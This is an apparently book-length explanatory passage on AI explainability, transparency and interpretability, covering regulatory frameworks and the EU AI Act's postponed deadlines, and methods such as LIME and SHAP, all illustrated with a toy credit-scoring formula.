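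The agency is also preparing a version for critical infrastructure, such as power and water. In *Concept Note*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) count explainability among the sector's "stringent requirements", alongside predictable behaviour and the ability to fail safely. They want to help infrastructure operators state what they need from AI in terms that developers and suppliers can act on. As of April 2026, the infrastructure version was a plan open for comment.

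The OECD adopted its AI principles in May 2019, and the following month G20 leaders welcomed a set drawn from them. The OECD revised its principles in 2023 and May 2024. It preferred specific terms such as "transparency" and "explainability" to the broader word "ethics", which the OECD's *Evolving with innovation* describes as tied to values that vary between cultures.

The OECD's principle on explanation concerns the affected person more directly than either of the other lists. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, its purpose is that people affected by an AI system should be able to understand the output, and those it harms should be able to challenge it. Under OECD (2024), the organisations behind the system should provide plain information about the data, factors or logic that led to an output, "where feasible and useful". That qualifier was not in the 2019 text. It is sensible because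 modern models are hard to explain, but it also gives a reluctant lender an excuse not to explain a decision.

### When an explanation gives away a secret

The qualities on these lists can conflict. NIST mentions a possible trade-off between interpretability and privacy, and the toy lender example shows how one can arise.

Suppose the lender publishes its formula so that everyone can see how it makes decisions. The formula shows that the lender refuses only people with both a low income and missed payments. A neighbour who hears that the lender refused the applicant now knows both facts about her, which he could only have guessed before.

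The lender might therefore keep the formula private and explain each decision only to the applicant concerned. But suppose she asks why her brother, who earns as little as she does, got a loan. The reason is that he has not missed any payments, which is private. The officer could instead tell her that an imaginary customer with her income and no missed payments would have got the loan. This doesn't directly disclose anyone's record, but she knows that her brother has a low income and that the bank approved him. With L = 1, his score must be 0.3 or 0.8, and only 0.3 leads to approval, so she can work out that his M is 0.

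Any truthful explanation that tells her missed payments made the difference will let her deduce something about her brother. If the model used hundreds of features, she could deduce much less about him, but a short explanation would also tell her less about the model. A reasonable compromise would be to give a regulator the whole formula in confidence, explain to applicants how their own data affected their results, and refuse to discuss other customers. Journalists and consumer groups would then be unable to check the formula themselves.

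NIST points out that analysis can show how large such a trade-off is but not how to resolve it, because that depends on which values matter most in the situation. It wants organisations to make the choice openly and be able to justify it. The European guidelines include a stricter condition that an organisation should not go ahead with the system in that form if it can find no ethically acceptable trade-off.

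Checking whether a model disadvantages an ethnic group usually requires knowing which applicants belong to it, but EU law gives data on ethnicity special protection. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) widened an existing exception, so more developers and users of AI systems may now process such data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and with safeguards.

### What the technical standards add

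None of the three lists specifies how much explanation is enough. Developers can turn to technical standards for guidance, though these are at different stages of development.

The most concrete is IEEE 7001, the engineering association IEEE's standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. It has separate scales for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each scale runs from 0 (no transparency) to 5. In 2021, the engineers who drafted the standard described the scale for users roughly as follows.

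| Level | What a drone operator would get |
|---|---|
| 1 | A manual with the general principles and some example situations |
| 2 | Interactive training with simulated flights |
| 3 | A short explanation, on request, of what the drone has just done |
| 4 | A short explanation, on request, of what the drone would do in a given situation |
| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to what the operator needs at the time |

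Level 3 would explain why the system did what it did, which was the first question on Gunning's list for DARPA. Level 4 would help the operator predict the drone's behaviour, which participants in the Oregon State experiment found difficult. Level 5 resembles the adaptive explanation that DARPA's managers still considered far off in 2021.

The scales are useful to a manager, who can write "level 3 for operators" in a purchase contract instead of "explainable", which would lead to arguments. But they describe what the user receives, and a user can receive a lot of explanation and still make poor decisions.

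ISO/IEC TS 6254, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in 2025, deals specifically with explainability and interpretability. It describes what different groups of people may want from an explanation and which methods could provide it, so it is more a guide to the options than a test that a product can pass or fail. "TS" stands for technical specification, which ISO uses when a subject is still too unsettled for a full international standard.

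Neither document gives a company the legal advantage of a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU has listed such a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the corresponding legal requirements. Without one, a company has to work out for itself how to show that its system is, for example, transparent enough. The standards for high-risk AI are late, which is one reason the EU has postponed part of its AI law.

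### From guidelines to law

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act based its requirements for high-risk systems on the expert group's guidelines, and the preamble to the final law of June 2024 lists all seven of the group's requirements. Traceability became a duty to build systems that keep logs. Transparency and human oversight became Articles 13 and 14, and Article 86 gives some affected people a right to an explanation. Data quality, accuracy and robustness also became legal requirements. The law left environmental well-being mostly to voluntary codes.

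On its *AI Act* page, the European Commission argues that a law is needed partly because it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged when applying for a job or a public benefit.

The strictest duties apply only to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists their use, and others because they are part of a product that already has to meet the EU safety rules listed in Annex I. The EU has postponed the duties for both groups.

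| High-risk system | Example | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III | Credit scoring, sorting job applications | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I | AI safety component in robot-assisted surgery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports the June vote on the change, with 423 members in favour, 57 against and 174 abstaining. The amending regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the original rules for Annex III would have started to apply. In its preamble, the European Union blames late standards and guidance and the slow creation of national enforcement authorities. It argues that keeping the original date could have greatly increased companies' costs.

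The toy lender's model scores credit, so it would come under Annex III. But the applicant may have to wait beyond December 2027 for the protection of the high-risk rules. They do not cover a system that was already on the market before they start to apply, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. In 2029, a customer whose bank uses a new model could therefore have more protection under the Act than a customer whose bank still uses one from 2026. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.

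How the rules affect a factory technician depends on what the software is for. The EU narrowed the definition of a safety component to AI whose maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that only improves efficiency or convenience does not count. A bearing monitor intended to reduce downtime would probably fall outside the definition, while one that stops a machine before a part breaks off and injures someone could fall within it. The requirements for AI in machinery will also come mainly through the EU's separate machinery law, and the Commission has to add them in time for August 2028.

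Lawmakers also relaxed the original Act's requirement that organisations ensure staff who work with AI know enough about it. Organisations now only have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. The European Union justifies the change by pointing to the burden on companies, especially small ones. But an explanation is of limited use to a loan officer who has never learned what a risk score means, and the change makes it easier for an employer to offer only a short online course.

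Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the requirements without fixing this. Someone who supports the requirements could also object to the delay, because it leaves affected people waiting. The EU argues that a transparency duty is difficult to follow or enforce while companies and authorities lack an agreed way to check compliance. That is a good argument only if the standards are ready by the new dates, and the amended Act applies on those dates even if they are not.

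### Can an AI system be trustworthy?

Some critics object to the word "trustworthy" itself. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, commented on the expert group's draft in *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group, argued in the newspaper article *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019) that only humans can be trustworthy, so it makes no sense to apply the word to machines.

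According to this objection, trust is more than an expectation that something will work. A friend who breaks a promise has let us down, but if a bridge collapses, we blame the people who built or inspected it. Calling software trustworthy could distract from the people who should answer for it. Unlike the toy model, the lender can apologise to the refused applicant and compensate her.

One reply is that engineers have long used "trustworthy" in a narrower sense. The High-Level Expert Group on AI describes dependability as the ability to deliver services that people "can justifiably" trust, which can apply to a bridge as well as a friend. The guidelines also cover the people and processes around a system, including who is accountable when it fails. NIST similarly calls trustworthiness a social concept. These replies work well enough for anyone who reads the full documents, but less well for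 people who only see "trustworthy AI" on a vendor's brochure.

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act* that EU lawmakers treat a system as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable and hope that public trust will follow. But trust also depends on other things, such as what people think of the authority that uses the system. People might distrust a sound system used by an unpopular agency, or trust a poor one used by a bank they like.

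Defenders of the Act can answer that a law can make systems safer even if nobody trusts them more, and that safer systems are worth having anyway. But the Commission has promised more, writing that the Act "ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer". The expert group also recommends explainability partly because it is crucial for building and maintaining users' trust. An organisation that explains its systems mainly to build trust may settle for a convincing explanation over an accurate one, as Miller's remark about creating trust suggests.

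Metzinger's larger complaint was about ethics washing, in which companies use a display of ethics to put off binding rules. He had helped draft a set of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit, such as lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. The group softened them into "critical concerns", a change he attributed largely to industry influence. He still thought the guidelines were the best anyone had produced.

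The EU has since addressed part of Metzinger's criticism. The guidelines led to the AI Act, which carries fines and has banned social scoring since February 2025, although it does not cover military weapons. The EU has made less progress on explanation, because the transparency and oversight duties that grew out of the guidelines will not apply to credit-scoring systems until December 2027 at the earliest, more than eight years after Metzinger's article.

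## How do transparency, interpretability and explainability differ?

Transparency is the availability of information about a system. Interpretability is how far a person can understand a model or its output directly, and explainability is the ability to give someone an account of how or why the system produced an output. A bank that promises "transparent" lending might mean that it will publish its scoring model (transparency), use a model simple enough for its staff to follow (interpretability), or write clear letters to the people it turns down (explainability). It can do any one of these without the others. Official and academic writers also use the three terms in conflicting ways, so it can be hard to tell what a given promise means.

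### The same words with different meanings

NIST gives each word its own question. Transparency can answer "what happened", explainability "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability "why" it did so and what the decision means to the user. For the applicant whom the toy lender refused, the answers might be:

- *What happened*: the model received L = 1 and M = 1 and produced a score of 0.8, and the bank refused the loan.
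- *How*: 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.8, which is above the limit of 0.5.
- *Why*: people with low incomes and missed payments have often failed to repay, and the bank does not want to lose its money.

ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 international standard on AI vocabulary, defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that people can understand. The standard says the aim is to answer the question "Why?", which NIST assigns to interpretability. A letter about the applicant's missed payments would therefore count towards interpretability for NIST and towards explainability for ISO.

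Academic definitions differ from both. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) criticized researchers for calling models interpretable without defining the term. He used "transparency" to mean understanding how a model works, which is closer to what NIST calls explainability, and distinguished three kinds of transparency.

| Kind of transparency | What it requires | The toy lender's formula |
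|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | A person can work through the whole model in a reasonable time | A clerk can calculate any score in under a minute |
| Decomposability | Every input, number and step has a meaning that a person can grasp | The 0.3 is what missed payments add to the risk of someone whose income is not low |
| Algorithmic transparency | People understand the training procedure well enough to prove how it will behave | Training again on the same loans would give the same four numbers |

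A model can have one of these properties and lack another. If the lender replaced income with a "lifestyle index" bought from a vendor, the clerk could still do the sum without knowing what that input meant. If the model used 3,000 clearly named features, each part would make sense, but nobody could work through the whole calculation. Lipton concluded that no type of model is interpretable by nature, since a very long list of rules can be harder to follow than a small neural network.

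He also warned that the numbers in a simple formula are less stable than they look. A model might link flu vaccination to a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether it also includes old age and weak immunity. Similarly, the lender's 0.3 for missed payments might shrink if the formula also included recent job loss.

Even these finer terms have second meanings. For Lipton, algorithmic transparency concerns the procedure that trains a model. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) uses the same term for the procedure a trained model follows to reach its output.

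Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, defines an interpretable model in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) as one whose designers have restricted its form so that it is useful to someone or respects what experts know about the subject. She contrasts this with an "explanation", which most of the field uses to mean a second model that imitates a black box. A survey by Arrieta and colleagues, which *NEWRON* (2021) summarises, draws a milder distinction. It treats interpretability as a passive feature of a model and explainability as an active one, which includes whatever people do to clarify how the model works.

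Rudin thinks such imitations must be wrong somewhere. If one matched the black box perfectly, people could use it instead. An imitation could also give the same answers as the black box for different reasons. Suppose a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal record but not race. Because age and record correlate with race in the data, an imitation based on race could match most of the predictions but would wrongly give race as the reason. She prefers to call these imitations "summaries of predictions". Her argument is strongest against explanations of a whole model. A narrower statement can be true of a black box, for example that an applicant would have got the loan without the missed payments.

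In *AI Research* (2020), NIST promised a guide to the field's "complex entanglement of terminology", but the agency no longer updates the page. An operations manager who buys an "interpretable" system should therefore ask the vendor who is supposed to understand it and what that understanding will allow them to do.

### Why a correct account can be useless

*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), written for NIST, explains the psychology behind the agency's definition of interpretability. It relies on fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people store information simultaneously as a detailed "verbatim" version, such as the exact number in a weather forecast, and as a "gist", which is what the information means to them given what they know and want. Someone planning a day at the beach might turn a 6% chance of rain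 into "essentially no chance of rain". People usually base decisions on the least precise version that still separates their options, so this beachgoer would probably make the same choice at 4% or 7%.

Broniatowski distinguishes an explanation, which describes the mechanism that led to an output, from an interpretation, which gives the output's meaning for a decision. His simplest example is a car's "check engine" light. The explanation is that the car's software detected an irregular flow of fuel, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. A mechanic may need the explanation, but most drivers can only use the interpretation.

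He also imagines an algorithm that recommends rejecting a rental applicant. A developer could explain this by listing the weights in the model's equation, entering the applicant's data and showing that the result falls below the threshold. An applicant who cannot read the equation would learn only that she failed, which she already knew. If the landlord tells her that the problem is her lack of rental history, she can do something about it. She doesn't need statistics to understand that explanation, only to know why landlords care whether someone has paid rent before.

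A shorter version of the developer's account would not necessarily help the applicant or the operations manager. Broniatowski divides a loan system into levels, with its purpose (recommending loans) at the top, followed by the credit score, the neural network, the computation and the physical machines. Moving down the levels answers "how", and moving up answers "why". A developer looking for a fault needs to move down. The applicant and the manager mostly need to move up, to find out what the score is for and whether it does its job. Cutting a list of three hundred weights to the three largest makes the explanation shorter but keeps it at the same level.

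Experts rely on gist more than novices do in their own fields, so giving the gist is not just a matter of simplifying answers for uneducated people. In another of Broniatowski's examples, someone has to choose between four models that detect malicious accounts. One has perfect precision, meaning that every account it flagged was malicious. A student might choose it for that reason, but an experienced modeller would suspect that the score was too good to be true. Perhaps the model flagged only a handful of obvious cases.

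Much of the evidence for the theory comes from research on how people handle risks, numbers and stories, including in medical decisions. Broniatowski describes the data on his distinction between explanation and interpretation as preliminary. A gist can also be short, memorable and wrong, as "missed payments mean refusal" is for the toy lender. Someone has to choose which gist to communicate, and a lender might choose one that discourages complaints.

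He also disagrees with Rudin about simple models. By her definition the toy formula is interpretable, but by his, giving it to the applicant would be an explanation, from which the applicant might learn nothing. He points out that calling linear models and decision trees interpretable assumes readers who know some data science.

### Meeting one goal without the others

Suppose the lender switched to a large neural network and published the code, the weights and a description of the training data. A journalist could check whether the model used postcodes, but the refused applicant couldn't tell from millions of weights why she was refused. The lender would be transparent, but its model would be too complex to follow and she would still have no explanation of the decision.

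The lender could instead keep its two-feature formula and treat it as a trade secret. Its loan officers could calculate every score by hand and notice if a clerical error had turned an M of 0 into a 1. The applicant would hear only that "the system has decided", a phrase from a similar example in *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025). Müller calls this "shallow opacity", because the lender could find out the reasons and give them if it wanted to. In "standard opacity", which would apply to the neural network, even experts cannot tell why the system reached its output. "Deep opacity" means that they could not possibly find out.

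COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, is a well-known example of a secret model. According to Rudin, its documentation suggests that people could follow the model if the company disclosed it. The score uses more than 130 inputs, and if staff mistype 1% of them, the chance of at least one error in a given person's form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. A defendant who cannot see the formula cannot tell whether an error mattered. The score also ignores how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

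Companies sometimes defend secrecy by arguing that people would otherwise game the system. Lipton gives an example from credit scoring, where people can improve their debt ratio by requesting a higher credit limit without spending more. Their scores rise even though they are no better able to repay. Rudin replies that this is a fault in the score. If it measured the right things, people could improve it only by becoming better borrowers. That is a good standard for designers, but few real scores are likely to meet it completely.

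Finally, the lender could keep its neural network secret but send letters that explain its decisions clearly. It might tell the applicant that it refused her because of her low income and missed payments, and that it would have approved the loan if she had paid on time. She would understand this and know what to do next. But if the network had relied on her postcode, the letter would be misleading, and neither she nor the loan officer could tell from reading it.

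| Goal | Question answered | Main audience | Evidence that it has been met | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | What is this system, what data does it use, and what did it do? | Regulators, auditors, journalists, operations managers | An outsider can get the records and reconstruct a decision | The information is public, but the people affected cannot use it |
| Interpretability | How do these inputs lead to this output? | Developers, and trained staff who check decisions | A person can predict the output for a new case from the model itself | Only specialists can read the model, or it has grown too large for anyone to follow |
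| Explainability | How or why did the system produce this output? | End users, operators, affected persons | The recipient can say what mattered and what to do next, and tests on the model confirm it | The account is clear but false, or true but useless to the recipient |

### Clear explanations and accurate ones

NIST has also tried to define what makes an explanation good. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, count any evidence or reasons for a system's output or process as an explanation, which covers both "how" and "why". Broniatowski is one of the authors, although his own paper from the same year separates the two. Their principles are:

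- *Explanation*: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- *Meaningful*: the people it is intended for understand the explanation.
- *Explanation accuracy*: the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output.
- *Knowledge limits*: the system operates only in the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The explanation principle requires very little, since even an unintelligible explanation would satisfy it. The next two principles set standards for the explanation's quality. Phillips and colleagues distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision. If the applicant's missed payments were a clerical error, "we refused you because of your income and missed payments" would be an accurate explanation of a wrong decision, and a valuable one, because she could point out the mistake.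 A bank could also correctly refuse someone who would have defaulted but give a false reason.

Knowledge limits are easy to overlook. In one of the paper's examples, a system that identifies birds should report that it found no bird if a user submits a picture of an apple. If the picture is too blurry, it should report that too. The toy lender has no such safeguard. Someone who has just arrived from abroad may have no payment history, but the model would record this as M = 0, the same as a perfect history. A bearing monitor could make a similar mistake on a type of machine that was not in its training data. In 2021, Phillips and colleagues knew of little work on testing whether systems recognise their limits.

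Clarity and accuracy often conflict because people have limited time and knowledge. Almost anyone can understand and act on the US National Weather Service alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", but it does not include the reason forecasters issued it. An engineer debugging the warning system would need pages of technical detail that would be useless to someone looking for shelter.

An explanation of the toy lender's model can be both readable and accurate because one sentence can cover the whole model. Suppose instead that the lender used 300 features. The two largest each added 0.1 to the applicant's risk, and the other 298 added an average of 0.001 each. A letter that named only the two largest would be easy to read, but it would account for 0.2 of her risk and leave out almost 0.3. A complete list would be accurate but probably too long for her to finish.

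Phillips and colleagues recommend that systems offer more than one type of explanation. The lender could write a short letter, make clear that it names only the main factors, and give the full list to applicants who ask. They also point out that people often fail to meet the four principles, so a human loan officer might not meet them either. Research on forensic scientists found that most of the ways they explain evidence to juries are misleading or easy to misunderstand, and people's accounts of their own decisions are largely unreliable.

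### Does a readable model have to be less accurate?

A lender could avoid much of this conflict by using a model that people can read. DARPA assumed that such models would usually be somewhat less accurate, and NIST lists the same trade-off among those that organisations might face. If the assumption is right, a lender that insists on a readable model will usually refuse more applicants who would have repaid and approve more who will default.

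Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data, such as tables with meaningful columns like age or income. She was particularly scornful of a chart in DARPA's call for proposals that showed accuracy falling as models became easier to explain, because it had no data behind it and no units on its axes. She also doubted that anyone could draw such a chart fairly, since it might compare a 1984 decision-tree method with a 2018 deep learning model.

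One of her counterexamples is a list of three rules that a computer learned from court data in Broward County, Florida. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if they are a man aged 18 to 20, are aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or have more than three prior offences. On the same data, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses 130 inputs. This reflects poorly on COMPAS, but it is weak evidence about modern black boxes because experts designed COMPAS by hand.

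Rudin's evidence from lending is more relevant. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. A team that included Rudin instead submitted a readable model that added up separate contributions from the features, and won a prize. She reports that the readable models performed as well as the black boxes.

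In an earlier project, she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The methods differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Understanding the results helped the team find mistakes in its data, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly. A comparison of the methods on a fixed set of data would have missed this improvement.

She also has a theoretical argument. A limited set of data usually allows many different models that are almost equally accurate, which she calls the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes at least one model that people can read. The difficulty is finding it. Her team's method for rule lists looks for the list with the lowest value of

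share of past cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

where λ (lambda) is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule has to reduce errors by at least one percentage point to earn its place. A list of 3 rules that is wrong 12% of the time would score 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15. A list of 15 rules that is wrong 8% of the time would score 0.08 + 0.15 = 0.23, so the method would choose the shorter one. The formula therefore allows for a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Rudin's claim is that in practice the price is often close to zero.

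Recent research on data in tables mostly supports her. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 readable methods with each other on 216 real datasets. It does not compare them with black boxes, but it cites a recent comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against the trade-off. Two kinds of readable model were consistently the best at predicting a number. No method was consistently the best at sorting cases into two groups, such as loans that will and will not default. A lender that gets poor results with one readable method should therefore try several others before deciding it needs a black box.

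Billa and colleagues also found an "interpretability tax", because methods that search for especially compact models took much longer to train. The extra time matters little to a bank that trains a model once a year. They judged simplicity by measures such as the size of a decision tree and did not ask people whether they understood the models.

*XNNTab* (2025) provides a more direct test, using a neural network for tables designed to be interpretable. On two datasets, the network did as well as every standard black box it was compared with. On another, it was slightly less accurate than two popular methods that combine many decision trees. Its designers call this "very little compromise", which is fair, though the difference might still matter to a large bank.

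Readable models are much harder to build for images and language. A single pixel means nothing, so a model that used only a short list of important pixels would still not be readable. Lipton points out that simple models often need engineers to convert raw data into elaborate features before they can compete with deep learning, and these features may be as hard to understand as a deep network.

Rudin answers with a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photo with parts of its training images. It might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because the head, throat and feathers resemble those in training images of that species. She reports that such networks were about as accurate as the black-box networks they were based on. But a neural network still computes the resemblance, so the user can see which parts matched but not why the network scored them as similar. No readable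 model can yet write or answer questions nearly as well as a large language model, so an organisation that needs these abilities has to accept a black box.

For certain high-stakes decisions based on tabular data, Rudin suggests a rule that organisations should not use a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. An operations manager could ask a vendor for these accuracy figures without waiting for a law.

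### Is it enough that a system works?

The philosopher Alex John London thinks the demand for explanation is often misplaced. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that it is still unclear why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors have also believed in treatments that had convincing explanations but turned out to harm patients. London concluded that carefully testing whether a system is accurate and reliable is more important than explaining how it works. If a hospital rejects the more accurate of two systems because nobody can explain it, patients may suffer. Lipton had similarly worried that winning doctors' trust with transparent models might conflict with improving health care.

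The usual argument for readable models is that a system can pass its tests for the wrong reasons. Lipton describes a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, and rated those with asthma as lower risk. This matched the hospital records because doctors had treated asthma patients more aggressively and saved more of them. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the pattern. But if doctors had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthma patients would have lost the treatment that had lowered their risk. Someone who knows about asthma can spot this problem in a readable model before any patient is harmed.

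London could reply that a test on old records is not enough, and that a proper trial would measure what happens when doctors use the system. That is true, but the trial would expose patients to the fault in order to discover it, and a small number of deaths among asthma patients might not show up in the overall results. A readable model does not guarantee that the fault will be found either, because, as Broniatowski notes, a reader needs medical knowledge to recognise that the asthma result is suspicious.

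How far testing can replace explanation depends on whether people can see the system's mistakes. A factory can test a bearing monitor by opening up machines, comparing the bearings with the monitor's warnings and counting the errors. If the monitor has a good record on the factory's own machines and someone keeps checking, a manager can reasonably use it without knowing how it works. A lender cannot check its refusals this way, because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Even if it could show that its model is right 95% of the time, this would not help an applicant discover that the lender had wrongly recorded missed payments against her.

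## How are explanations produced, and do they match what the model did?

An organisation can explain a readable model's decision by showing how the model reached it, but a black box needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the output. Free software can generate such explanations in seconds, usually as a chart of reasons. It is much harder to find out whether the chart is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model did.

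With a real black box, nobody has the correct explanation to compare the chart with. The toy lender's formula is known, so anyone can check an explanation against it. The formula is Risk = 0.1 + 0.2L + 0.3M + 0.2LM, where L is 1 for low income, M is 1 for missed payments, and each is otherwise 0. An applicant scores 0.1 with neither problem, 0.3 with low income only, 0.4 with missed payments only, and 0.8 with both. The lender refuses anyone who scores 0.5 or above.

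### Models that people can read

End users are likely to meet three kinds of readable model: short rule lists, scorecards and additive models. A scorecard gives a fixed number of points for each answer on a form and compares the total with a limit. An additive model also adds up one contribution per feature, but each contribution can follow a curve. For example, the risk might fall steeply as income rises to £25,000 and hardly change after that. In each case, the user sees the rule, points or curve that led to the result.

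The toy lender could replace its formula with one rule that refuses anyone with both a low income and missed payments and approves everyone else. This rule gives the right decision for all four applicants but leaves out the scores, so a loan officer could not see that an applicant with a score of 0.4 only just got the loan.

A scorecard would have a different problem, because fixed points per feature cannot reproduce the extra 0.2 for having both. The closest it can get, if all four applicants count equally, is

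Risk = 0.05 + 0.3L + 0.4M

which is wrong by 0.05 for everyone, although all four decisions are still correct. If the lender makes its decisions with this scorecard, the points are a faithful explanation. If it decides with the original formula and uses the scorecard only to write letters, the scorecard is an imitation. Were the lender to lower its limit to 0.45, the imitation would refuse the applicant with only missed payments, whom the real model would approve.

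### LIME

The imitation does not have to cover every applicant. LIME, DARPA's example of model induction, imitates the black box only in the neighbourhood of one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe how it works, in four steps:

1. Make thousands of altered copies of the case, for example by removing random words from an email.
2. Run the copies through the black box and record the outputs.
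3. Give more weight to the copies that are most like the original.
4. Find a simple model that matches the recorded outputs as closely as possible while using only a few features.

The method chooses the simple model *g* that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here *f* is the black box, πₓ gives the weight of each copy according to its closeness to the original case *x*, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues simply banned explanations with more than a set number of words. L measures how badly *g* imitates *f*:

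L = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

For each copy *z*, the method squares the difference between the two models' outputs and multiplies it by the copy's weight. *z′* is a simplified description of the copy that a person could understand, such as a list of the words it contains. The user sees a short bar chart of the features that counted for and against the output. This is a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each feature a number for its share in the result.

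Suppose LIME had only the four toy applicants. If it weighted them equally, it would produce the scorecard above, and the refused applicant's chart would show 0.3 for low income and 0.4 for missed payments. If it left out the applicant with neither problem, who is the least like the refused applicant, the best fit would be −0.1 + 0.4L + 0.5M, and the refused applicant's chart would show 0.4 and 0.5. This fit is exactly right for the other three but gives the applicant left out an impossible risk of −0.1. Someone has to decide how large the neighbourhood is, and the refused applicant would not know about this choice.

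LIME can still reveal serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a model that classified online messages as being about Christianity or atheism. The model was 94% accurate on test data, but the explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. A developer who looked only at the accuracy would probably have trusted the model.

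The paper that introduced LIME also describes its limits. If a model classifies sepia-toned photos as "retro", an explanation made of patches of the photo cannot express the reason. If the black box's behavior is complicated even for cases close to the one being explained, there may be no simple model that imitates it well. The paper suggests showing users an estimate of how well the simple model fits, which would help an officer decide how seriously to take the chart. Because the copies are random, LIME can also give different explanations of the same decision on different runs. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this source of uncertainty.

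### SHAP

SHAP also gives each feature a number, but it starts from a problem in game theory: how to divide a team's winnings fairly when the players contributed different amounts. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated features as the players and the model's output as the winnings. The contribution of feature *i* is its Shapley value:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

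The sum runs over every set S of the other features, including the empty set. |S| is the number of features in S, and *n* is the total number of features. The second bracket is the change in the output when feature *i* joins S. The first bracket weights each change so that the sum is an average over every order in which the features could join.

The toy model has only two orders. Features that have not joined yet need some value, so the calculation also needs a reference applicant. Take one with neither problem, who scores 0.1. If low income joins first, the score rises from 0.1 to 0.3, and missed payments then raise it to 0.8. The contributions are 0.2 and 0.5. If missed payments join first, the score rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and then to 0.8, so low income contributes 0.4 and missed payments 0.3. The averages are:

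Low income: (0.2 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.3
Missed payments: (0.5 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.4

Together with the starting score of 0.1, they add up to exactly 0.8. The model adds an extra 0.2 for having both problems, but the explanation splits this equally between them, so the refused applicant cannot see that the combination mattered.

Now suppose the lender compares her with a customer who has the same low income but has not missed any payments. That customer scores 0.3. Income now contributes nothing, and missed payments contribute the whole difference of 0.5.

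| Reference | Starting score | Low income adds | Missed payments add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Low income only | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Missed payments only | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Half "neither", half "low income only" | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

Every row is correct and adds up to 0.8. The model and the decision are the same in each row, but depending on the reference, a letter could list her income as a major reason, the only reason or not a reason. A lender that preferred not to discuss income could choose the second row without saying anything false.

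In practice, the reference is usually a sample of many people, as in the last row. An operator would have a similar problem with a bearing monitor. High temperature might explain most of a warning when the machine is compared with a new one, but vibration might explain all of it when the machine is compared with its own state yesterday, when it was just as hot.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only contributions of this kind that meet three conditions: they add up to the model's output, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's contribution does not fall if the model changes to depend on it more. This is a good argument for dividing the score this way once someone has chosen the reference, but it does not help with that choice.

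The calculation also becomes very long as features are added. Two features have 4 possible combinations, but 30 have more than a billion, so software usually estimates the values from a sample. A common shortcut is to assume that features are independent. The software may then test the model on people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job, and the model's output for them becomes part of a real applicant's explanation.

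### Charts for the whole model

An operations manager needs to know how the model treats applicants in general. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) describes two common charts for this. A partial dependence plot shows the model's average output for each value of a feature. An individual conditional expectation plot has a separate line for each person.

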